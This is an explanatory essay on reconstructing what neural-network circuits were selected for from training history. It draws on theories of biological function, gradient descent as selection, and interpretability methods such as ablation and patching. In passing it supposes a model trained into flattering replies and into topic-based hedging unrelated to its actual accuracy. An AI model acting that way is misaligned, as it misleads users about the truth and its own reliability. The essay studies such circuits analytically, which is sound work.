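# Reconstructing what a neural network circuit was selected for from its training history

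## Functions, circuits and training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers don't choose these numbers by hand. They design an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts the numbers on examples until the network performs well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability analyse trained networks to find those mechanisms, and have identified parts that do recognisable jobs.

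A biologist can ask what an organ contributes to an animal and why animals of that kind have it. The same two questions apply to a part of a neural network. Their answers can differ, because a part may do something useful today that had no bearing on why training produced it. Biologists mostly have to infer an organ's history from fossils and living relatives, but a developer can save nearly all of a network's training history because training happens on a computer.

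### How training shapes a network

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. A language model uses its weights to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that came next and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 yields about 2.3.

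The program then works out the gradient, which lists for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the current batch of examples, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. If the gradient for one weight is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the step lowers that weight by 0.0002. The formula has no term for the parts of the network or the jobs they do. Each weight moves because, to a first approximation, the move lowers the loss on that batch, and the network's mechanisms result from many thousands of such moves. A loss pressure is the push that one term of the loss exerts on the weights over some set of training examples.

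A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. For *Pythia*, a suite of 16 language models for research, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training began, ten over the first 512 steps (at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on), and then one every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. They also released tools that reconstruct the exact contents of every batch, so a researcher can find out which text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

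Most current language models go through several kinds of training in sequence. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised finetuning uses the same sort of loss on example replies to instructions. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better. One approach trains a separate reward model on these judgements, then trains the network against its scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The DPO loss falls as the network makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. In reinforcement learning,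 the network writes its own replies, a program or a reward model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring replies more likely.

The open model family Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The versions that users talk to then went through supervised finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. A research version, RL-Zero, skips the first two and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues released the data and intermediate checkpoints for the whole sequence. This order is a convention, and other developers depart from it. For example, Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread*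 (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights and applies a different loss. A circuit that formed because it helped predict web text may survive reinforcement learning for a different reason. Later training may also give an existing structure a new role, which is called co-option. The question of why a network has a certain part may therefore need a separate answer for each stage.

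### Circuits and the experiments that find them

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position. Activations are the values these components produce as the network runs. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. These components can be attention heads, neurons or learned features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something in the input. There may be no single right way to divide a network into components. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the useful level of description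 depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, as it does in biology.

The induction head is among the best-studied examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated sequence. At every position, the earlier head records the preceding token. The later head, the induction head proper, attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token there. If "Mrs" came before "Dursley" earlier in a passage, the next "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and make that token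 more probable.

They also found that in models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is known as in-context learning. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes in prediction over that window involved tokens that recur. The model became far better at finishing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". Induction heads therefore make some predictions worse, and they can lower the loss overall only if repetition is common enough in the training text. More recently, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed the process mathematically in a simplified transformer.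 In that model, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance.

The simplest way to find out what a component does in a finished network is ablation, which means disabling the component, or replacing its activity with something uninformative, and seeing what changes. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models, in-context learning dropped sharply, and models built only from attention heads lost almost all of it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with a control. On an artificial sequence task, setting the output of every induction head to zero brought models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) down to chance. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance.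 Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference, so the damage was not a general effect of losing heads.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves some activations, and inserts them into a run on a second prompt that differs in one respect. For an induction head, the prompts could be "Mrs Potter smiled. Mrs" and "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs". If inserting the head's output from the Potter run into the Dursley run shifts the prediction towards "Potter", the head carries information about which name came earlier. Both prompts are in English and call for a surname, so the experiment does not pick out the components that handle those facts. Ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, disturbs everything the component was carrying at once.

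The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Suppose a model produces the behaviour on one prompt but not on a corrupted version of it. Inserting activations from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two components must both work before a third can act, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but when both are corrupted, repairing only one does not restore it.

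### Two meanings of "function"

The heart pumps blood and makes a sound. Philosophers disagree about why pumping is its function and making the sound is not.

On the causal-role view, a part's function is what it now contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) gave this view its standard form. The analysis starts with a capacity that needs explaining, such as the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen and waste around the body, and breaks it down into simpler capacities that the parts supply. It includes the heart's pumping but not the sound the heart makes. A part's function always depends on the capacity chosen, so the sound does contribute in an account of how a doctor with a stethoscope diagnoses a leaking valve.

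Cummins argued against an assumption he found in almost all the earlier literature, that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. He imagined a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building and lodged upright in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so indicating the time is its function, but the shadow is not why the stone is there. He thought the same was true of hearts and chlorophyll. In his view, what a heart does helps explain circulation but not why there are hearts.

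Etiological theories (the word means "concerning causes"), unlike Cummins's, hold that a thing's function helps explain why it is there. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition counts too many effects as functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright later conceded. A man grips a live pole, and the current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, but hardly anyone would call that its function. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) tied function to selection instead. For Neander, the function of an organ is to do whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so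 caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Past hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners leave descendants with hearts. The sound they made was a by-product and played no part in this selection.

The etiological theory appeals to past effects, so it doesn't require anything to cause its own existence. It also accounts for malfunction, since a heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its function, whereas on Cummins's account a part must be capable of an activity to have it as a function. But what a trait is selected for can change over time. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that were selected for flight, so some etiological theorists count only recent selection. A network trained in several stages raises the same difficulty.

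Critics of the etiological view object that it makes William Harvey's success a matter of luck, because he worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century with no idea of natural selection. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) discusses this objection and others, including that on the etiological view a useful new trait has no function when it first appears. A defender can reply that Harvey found the heart's causal role, which happened to coincide with the effect that selection had favoured. An interpretability researcher who has only the finished network is in much the same position as Harvey, but has less reason to expect a circuit's causal role to match what it was selected for when several different losses have shaped the same weights.

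Induction heads illustrate the difference between causal-role and etiological function. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy repeated random tokens and also help translate between English, French and German. Both effects belong to the heads' causal-role function, each relative to a different capacity. The heads' etiological function depends on which effect explains why they formed, or why later training kept them, and examining the finished heads does not settle this. Attributing an etiological function to them also assumes that gradient descent is enough like selection for the term to apply, which is disputed.

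### Two networks with the same weights

The question is hardest for self-monitoring circuits, whose activity depends on the network's own internal states and affects what the network goes on to do or report. Any component in a later layer depends on internal states in a weak sense, since its input includes the output of earlier layers. The interesting cases are circuits that respond to a property of the processing itself, such as how closely two candidate answers compete, and not merely to the input text.

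Suppose that two networks each contain a circuit that becomes active when the network's answer is likely to be wrong, and that makes the network add a phrase such as "I may be mistaken". Trainers gave the first, error-trained network questions on every subject, and rewarded it for expressing doubt when its answer was wrong and for leaving doubt out when its answer was right. The second, topic-trained network's trainers rewarded cautious wording whenever a question concerned medicines or tax law, and never checked the answers. That network happened to be unreliable on those subjects, so a circuit sensitive to competing answers was active for most of the rewarded questions, produced the cautious wording, and grew stronger as a result. Suppose also that both training runs ended with exactly the same weights. This would almost never happen in practice, but assuming it leaves history as the only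 difference between the networks.

Ablating the circuit makes both networks stop expressing doubt on exactly the same questions. Patching also gives matching results, as would any other experiment on the finished networks, because the outcome depends only on the weights, the input and the intervention. The circuit therefore has the same causal-role function in both networks.

The circuit has a different etiological function in each network, so different outcomes count as failures. Suppose the network correctly answers a question about a drug dose, with no close competing answer, so the circuit stays inactive. The circuit has worked properly in the error-trained network but failed in the topic-trained one, where training strengthened it for producing caution about medicines. Now suppose the network gives a wrong answer about the length of a river and the circuit becomes active. This is a success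 in the error-trained network, but in the topic-trained one it is a by-product, like the sound of the heart. A follower of Cummins may reply that none of this affects how either network will behave, which is correct as long as training has stopped. Resuming each network's old training would put pressure on the circuit to follow the subject of the question more closely in the topic-trained network, but not in the error-trained one.

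History matters most to teleological theories of mental content, which hold that what an internal state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most defenders of these theories understand function etiologically, in terms of history, and accept that physical replicas can differ in what their states refer to. Part of the theories' appeal is that function supplies a standard of error, since a state can misrepresent what its producer or user was supposed to respond to. On such a theory, the circuit's activity in the error-trained network represents that the network's own present answer is probably wrong, while the same activity in the topic-trained network represents, if anything, that the question concerns medicines or tax law. Only the error-trained network would then have an inner monitor, meaning a part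 that represents the system's own states, although no measurement of the finished weights could tell the two networks apart. Williams and colleagues mention other theories that base content on the information a state carries or on structural correspondence. If these make no appeal to history, both networks monitor themselves equally. For anyone who accepts the teleological view, evidence that an inner monitor exists has to include evidence about what training rewarded it for tracking.

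## Does training by gradient descent count as selection?

Millikan and Neander tied function to selection, and selection in the strict sense needs a population whose members vary and reproduce, with some kinds leaving more offspring than others because of what they do. A training run has a single network that does not reproduce, and a program calculates which way to change each weight. If this rules out selection, then training never selected a circuit for anything, and the two doubt-expressing networks with identical weights do not differ in function after all.

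Philosophers added selection to theories of function to exclude things that merely keep themselves going, such as the man's grip on the live pole. Training produces similar cases. One common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the input is negative on every training example, the output never affects the loss, so the gradient for the neuron's weights is zero and the updates don't change them. Engineers call this a dead neuron, and its zero output keeps itself going. A useful theory of function for networks has to exclude that output while still allowing an induction head's copying to count as a function.

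### Selection without reproduction

Millikan's definition of function, which Roloff (2023) sets out in detail in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, requires both copying and comparison. One thing reproduces another if it has certain features because the other had them, as a photocopy has the marks of the original. An item has the function F if (1) its ancestors did F, (2) having some character C helped them do it, so that C and F were correlated across a group that also included things without C, and (3) this correlation helps explain why the item exists. For example, hearts of one structure pumped blood more often than hearts of another, so the genes behind the first structure spread.

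The copying requirement excludes much of the brain. Synapses, the connections between neurons, do not copy themselves, and writing is too recent for evolution to have selected a brain area for reading. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, therefore widened the theory so that a trait's function is an effect that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some members last while others do not.

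Garson's later work gives the example of an octopus with a neuron that fires at the sight of a crab. The neuron connects to two others, one causing attack and the other retreat. The connections start out equally strong. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain signal inhibits the connection to the attack neuron. The connection to the retreat neuron survives, and on Garson's theory its function is now to cause retreat from crabs. It outlasted the other connection because of their different effects, although neither reproduced.

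Roloff objects that anyone who accepts differential retention has to say what the population is, or functions will turn up everywhere. Soft rocks on a beach wear away faster than hard ones, but that doesn't give a rock's hardness a function. Garson excludes the beach by requiring that members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, and that nearly all the possible interactions of this kind occur. But three rocks in a pile, jostled by the waves, all grind against one another and so fully meet the requirement. Peter Schulte proposes that the members must also compete. That would put predators and their prey in one population, though biologists count them as separate. In the octopus, the population would include other neurons competing for the same nutrients, and arguably the neurons of rival animals.

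Roloff also doubts that persistence without reproduction can explain why something has one trait instead of another. Selection among animals can explain this because reproduction lets a trait spread. A population that doesn't reproduce can only shrink, and each survivor lasts as a whole, with nearly all of its properties, so its persistence explains only why that individual is still there. Roloff concludes that functions from persistence are at best marginal cases.

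### Looking for a population in a network

Developers often train several versions of a network and keep the one that scores best. This is selection from a real population, but the population is a few whole networks, and the choice among them rarely depends on one circuit.

The successive states of a single network fit Millikan's definition of copying well. Each state resembles the previous one because the update starts from the previous weights, and a different weight at step 1,000 would almost certainly have led to a different weight at step 1,001. But Millikan pointed out that the Earth's position and velocity reproduce themselves from year to year in the same sense. A sequence of checkpoints, like the Earth's orbit, includes no competing variant that did worse.

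Attention heads are a better candidate. They start with random weights, and any of several could learn to copy repeated text. Once one does, the loss on repeated text falls, which leaves less gradient to push the others the same way. One head's success therefore makes the others less likely to succeed, as Schulte's proposal requires. But Roloff's boundary problem returns, because each head's gradient depends on the output of the rest of the network, and neurons may take over part of a head's function. The population then expands to include every component. The losing head also doesn't disappear, since its weights keep changing, perhaps towards another function.

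Garson's own theory also makes it harder to count gradient descent as selection. It treats neural selection as the source of new functions and distinguishes it from neural construction, in which activity builds up connections without competition between them. Much of gradient descent looks like construction, since an update strengthens a useful weight whether or not it weakens another.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to selection, because high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. Garson and Millikan both count trial-and-error learning in animals, where rewarded behaviour recurs, as a selection process. But in reinforcement learning it is the replies that vary and recur, while the circuits that produce them still change by gradient steps, as they do in pretraining.

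Gradient descent calculates a derivative for each weight (its entry in the gradient) instead of selecting from a population. Each derivative in effect compares the network with close neighbours that never exist. This comparison resembles the contrast in Millikan's definition between things with a character and things without it, although here the things without it are hypothetical. The calculation also weakens Roloff's second objection when applied to networks. Because each weight has its own derivative, training does not keep or discard the network as a whole, and new structures such as induction heads can form and grow.

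### What the mathematics has in common

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms share one mathematical form. The starting point is the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is a measurable trait, such as beak length, θ̄ is its average over the population, and Δ is the change over one round. Each variant has a relative fitness w, the factor by which its share of the population grows or shrinks. The covariance Cov(w, θ) is positive when variants with more of the trait do better. E is an average over the variants, weighted by their starting shares, and the Δθ inside it is any change in a variant's own trait value, such as a difference between parent and offspring.

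Suppose half of a population has θ = 0 and half has θ = 1, with fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. The second half grows to a 60% share, so the average θ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The covariance between fitness and θ is 0.1, which accounts for the whole rise. If every offspring's θ were 0.05 higher than its parent's, the second term would add another 0.05.

If a single network is treated as the whole population, its share is 100% before and after the step, so w is 1, and the covariance is zero because there is only one variant. The whole gradient step falls into the second term, which covers changes that do not come from one variant outdoing another. On this literal reading, the step contains no selection between variants.

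Frank gets to gradient descent by a different route. With many traits, the first term of the Price equation equals **M f**, where **M** is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances and **f** lists the slope of fitness against each trait with the others held fixed. Let the population crowd ever more tightly around its average, and the slopes become gradients. The variances shrink towards zero, so Frank replaces **M** with another measure of scale. Two further terms complete what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

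Δθ = **M f** + **b** + ξ

In a network, θ is the list of all the weights. The force **f** is usually the gradient of performance, and the metric **M** scales the movement in each direction. The bias **b** covers changes from sources other than the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps. The noise ξ averages to zero. In plain gradient descent, **f** is −∇L, **M** multiplies every direction by the learning rate η, and the other two terms are zero, so the update is Δθ = −η∇L. Choosing batches at random adds noise. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adds momentum and gives each weight its own scale.

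In a species, **M** measures existing variation, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, however useful a change would be. For plain gradient descent, Frank replaces **M** with η, which an engineer chooses and which does not depend on a population, so any weight with a nonzero gradient will move. Frank also states that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation holds even for the rocks on the beach, whose average hardness rises because hardness covaries with survival, so fitting the equation is not enough for a circuit to have a function.

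The shared form does establish the narrower point that change follows the slope of performance in both processes. To a first approximation, then, a gradient step literally moves a weight in a certain direction because moving it that way lowers the loss. An etiological theory needs this kind of causal link between an effect and the structure that produces it.

### Functions from feedback

Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) treats this causal link as sufficient, even without a population. On this theory, a system's functions include outcomes that it produces reliably and that have been stabilised by a suitable history, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents the theory as a response to Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary exact physical duplicate of a person, which has no past. Strict evolutionary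 theories imply that Swampman's thoughts have no content. If learning can confer functions, Swampman could acquire them within its own lifetime.

The loss provides feedback in the required sense because a circuit affects the output, the output affects the loss, and the resulting gradient changes the circuit. The feedback requirement also rules out the dead neuron. Its inactivity explains why it persists, but it gets no feedback about success or failure.

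A second argument stays closer to Millikan. Roloff suggests that the octopus's brain has an evolved mechanism whose function is to strengthen whatever connections led to success. If the mechanism strengthens a connection for causing a certain behaviour, the connection inherits that behaviour as a derived function. This doesn't require a population of synapses. The same reasoning applies to training. Engineers copy optimisation algorithms from project to project because those algorithms lower losses, so the algorithms have functions even by Millikan's strict standard. A head that such an algorithm strengthens for copying repeated text would then inherit copying as its function.

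Both routes allow a circuit to have a function that depends on its training history, without implying that training is a small-scale version of natural selection. Someone who reserves "selection" for populations can say "stabilisation by feedback" instead, but would need the same evidence to decide what a circuit is for.

### What language-model training selects for

Philosophers have debated a similar question, whether a language model's internal states can refer to anything outside language. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a state can do so if it carries information about something in the world and its history has given it the function of carrying that information. Text supplies the information indirectly, because its writers were dealing with the world. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium although they have only heard of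 it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. When human raters rank replies for truthfulness and developers finetune on the rankings, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a failure. The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies on Shea for the claim that learning may be enough without selection, whereas the published version (2026) requires a "history of selection". The versions differ less than they seem to, because in a Brains Blog post about the paper Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning and training as ways of being selected. They add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may suffice in tightly constrained domains such as board games.

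*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses one such case. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using a separate classifier, they could then determine the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Editing the activations changed the predicted moves in the expected way, so the network was using that information.

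Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection. In their view, the crucial difference from natural selection is that mutations are random while weight updates follow the direction of lower loss. They think this does not matter, because both processes create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They are right about direction, since a breeder who could choose each mutation would still be breeding for something. But training also lacks a population, which is a bigger difference that their reply does not address. Optimisation is also too weak a standard, because a ball rolling downhill lowers its potential energy, yet it has not malfunctioned if it lodges halfway down. Their conclusion is safer if it rests on feedback, since training changes a component according to that component's own effect on success.

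The dispute then shifts to what the training history selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together. It argues that finetuning redirects these states towards what people believe, as expressed in text and ratings, and not towards the world itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes the related complaint that a language model's history gets its connection with the world from human raters.

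This is a serious objection to the argument from truthfulness ratings. If a rater mistakenly thinks a claim is true, they will rate it highly, and the update will favour the rater's belief over the fact. When raters are right, their ratings can't be used to tell whether training favours the belief or the fact. The objection is weaker when a program runs the model's code or checks its arithmetic, because no rater's opinion enters the score. It is also weaker for Othello, where the legal moves depend on the position of the pieces, whatever anyone believes about it. We therefore have to work out what training selects for separately for each loss and dataset. For example, a circuit that expresses doubt could come from training on raters' disagreement or from training against a reliable answer key, and the score would depend on actual error only in the second case.

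### Functions from deployment

Another position does not rely on training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, starts from the premise that AI systems are artefacts, and that people's purposes usually determine what artefacts are for. This is hard to apply to a network's parts, because nobody designs them. The paper reports Hurshman's argument in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that components of opaque networks do not get functions from their designers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do.

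According to the conference paper, people's intentions can give components functions indirectly. A system has the deployment function G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to G by doing F, whether or not anyone knows this. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater. They did not know about the minerals inside it that form fracture-resistant plates, but on this account forming those plates was the minerals' function. Likewise, a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text, and any component that helps it answer has a function too.

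This is a good reply to Hurshman. It also adds to Cummins's causal-role view, which lets the analyst pick any capacity, by making the users' purpose a standard that the system can fail to meet. The paper also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research better than historical ones because researchers mostly want to know how components contribute to a model's current uses, which is fair for someone trying to repair a fault.

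But a deployment function cannot explain why a circuit formed, because it can change while the weights stay the same. If one company uses a model to answer medical questions and another uses the same model to write fiction, a circuit that expresses doubt may have a function in the first product and none in the second. Deployment functions also explain little about circuits that nobody wants. Suppose raters preferred flattering replies and training built a circuit that produces flattery. The circuit does not help a deployer who wants accurate answers, so it has no deployment function relative to that aim. Its training history still explains why it is there, and a developer would need to know that history to prevent the next model from acquiring such a circuit.

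### Selection of and selection for

Even when feedback clearly built a structure, it may be unclear which of the structure's effects was responsible. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to illustrate the problem. The toy contains balls of several sizes and a series of levels with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and no others are. When a child shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls pass through the holes by being small and would do so whatever their colour.

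The same distinction applies to the effects of a circuit, such as an induction head's copying and its help with translation. The gradient for each weight is a single number that sums over everything the weight does on the batch, so having a derivative for each weight does not provide a separate record of each effect.

A by-product is a structure or effect that training produced for some reason other than its own benefit. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made by-products a central topic in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). When a dome rests on rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces always form where the arches meet. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of treating every trait as an adaptation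 and of accepting any plausible story about its use. An interpretability researcher who finds a neat circuit and can think of a use for it risks making the same mistake.

By-products arise somewhat differently in networks and in species. In Frank's notation, a species' matrix **M** has entries for pairs of traits that vary together, so selection for one trait also changes the other. In plain gradient descent, **M** has no such entries. By-products there come mainly from shared weights, because a change that improves one computation alters every other computation that uses the same weights. Others come from the architecture, the random starting weights or noise in the choice of batches.

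A by-product can later become useful. The artists in Venice used the spaces between the arches, and later training can likewise use an existing circuit. This is co-option, and it gives a circuit separate histories for its origin and its later role. For example, during pretraining a model might acquire a circuit that detects inconsistencies in text, and reinforcement learning might then connect it to the model's expressions of doubt. The effect that explains why the circuit formed would differ from the one that explains its present connections.

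Some theories count only recent selection. In Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. The eyes of a fish species that has lived in dark caves for many generations were originally selected for sight, but selection for sight no longer maintains them. For a network, the corresponding question is whether a circuit still lowered the loss in the last stages of training.

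A circuit's survival in a network is weaker evidence of continuing benefit than a trait's survival in a species. Mutation gradually damages traits that are no longer useful, whereas gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged when its gradient is zero. Many training set-ups also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, so an unused circuit will tend to fade. Updates that serve other tasks may damage it too. But finetuning is often short, and a circuit can survive it simply because these effects were too weak to remove it.

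### Four conditions

These distinctions determine what the evidence has to show before anyone can say that training selected a circuit for an effect F:

1. **Benefit:** doing F lowered the training loss.
2. **Causation:** that benefit is why the updates built the circuit.
3. **Specificity:** F did the work, and not some other effect that went along with it.
4. **Persistence:** the benefit went on keeping the circuit in place.

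In reinforcement learning, "lowered the loss" means "raised the reward". All four conditions apply separately to each stage of training, so a circuit may meet them for one effect in pretraining and for another in finetuning.

The dead neuron fails on benefit, since its inactivity never improved a prediction. A component that was useful at its random initialization can pass on benefit but fail on causation, because no update built it. Greenness in Sober's toy fails on specificity. A circuit that helped in pretraining but went unused throughout finetuning fails on persistence for that later stage, though its earlier history still explains its origin. A co-opted circuit can fail on causation for its new role, because training didn't build it for that role, and still pass on persistence if the new benefit is what now keeps it there.

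The two networks have the same weights but differ in which specific feature determined reward during training. In the topic-trained network, flagging errors was correlated with reward, but the reward depended on the subject of the question. In the error-trained network, reward depended on the errors themselves, so training selected the circuit for flagging them.

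## What a finished network shows and what saved checkpoints add

A researcher who has only the final weights can still learn something about benefit, the first of the four conditions. If ablating a circuit raises the loss on ordinary text, the circuit is lowering that loss now. Training may have built the circuit for that reason, but the ablation can't establish this because it measures the finished network, not an earlier one.

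### What an ablation leaves open

By the time a researcher ablates a component, the rest of the network has adapted to it. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, the resulting damage therefore cannot show whether the network needed to learn the component. A network that never had it might have performed just as well by other means.

Naomi Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how a useless component could look important. Suppose an attention head learns to track grammar early in training, and the network later develops a better method that does not use it. Other components have meanwhile learned to cancel the parts of the head's output that get in the way. Removing the head leaves them with nothing to cancel, so their corrections make predictions worse. The ablation makes the head seem important for tracking grammar, but it is a leftover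 from earlier in training, like the human tailbone.

A small ablation effect can also mislead. If two heads copy repeated text, removing either one may change little because the other still does the copying. A component can also matter only during training. Saphra compares this to webbing that an animal uses for gliding before wings evolve. Ablating such a component at the end of training would have no effect, even though the network needed it to reach the final solution.

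The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed groups of heads from models of about a billion parameters and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. In one test on Pythia, the loss rose by about two standard deviations more than in the controls, while the raw score for the correct token fell by more than fifty. The circuit would have seemed marginal if judged by the loss alone. Xu attributes the difference between the two measures to later components partly reconstructing what the missing heads supplied.

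### Several explanations for one network

A researcher has to find a circuit before ablating it, and there may be no single circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every sub-network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also found 25 ways of reading the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations exactly.

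Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing those neurons always changed the output exactly as changing the algorithm's step would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

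Méloux and colleagues accept that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness is harder to give up in a claim about selection, because such a claim names one effect as the reason for a structure. If two incompatible accounts of what some neurons compute both pass every test, neither is enough to identify the effect that training selected for. The loss may not settle which account is right either, since in this case it rewarded only correct outputs. Nobody can search a language model as exhaustively, so it is unclear how common the problem is there.

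### Inferring history from structure

Present structure sometimes supports a conclusion about the past. Elber-Dorozko, in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, compares how flies and mice track which way they are facing. In the fly, the relevant neurons form a physical ring, and the position of the activity on the ring matches the fly's heading. In the mouse, the neurons are scattered, and a ring appears only in a statistical analysis of their combined activity. Both arrangements could play the same causal role, but the fly's is much harder to explain without selection for representing direction. A causal-role function can't explain why the arrangement exists, just as mercury's use in thermometers doesn't explain why it expands when heated.

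Something similar may hold for an induction head. A head is unlikely to match and copy arbitrary tokens by accident, so it is reasonable to infer that training shaped it to copy. The inference does not show which text or training stage was responsible. It also depends on knowing what else produces order in a network, since training can produce order that has little to do with the task.

In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, for example, De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) score how well connected each neuron is by multiplying its share of the weight entering its layer by its share of the weight leaving that layer. When the starting weights are small and nearly uniform, neurons with slightly better connections gain further at their neighbours' expense. Well-connected neurons in successive layers then link strongly to each other, forming a channel of strong weights from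 input to output. Later in training, the channel becomes alternately wider and narrower from one layer to the next. De Jong and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically, then found it in networks trained on artificial clusters, handwritten digits, wine quality and Californian house prices.

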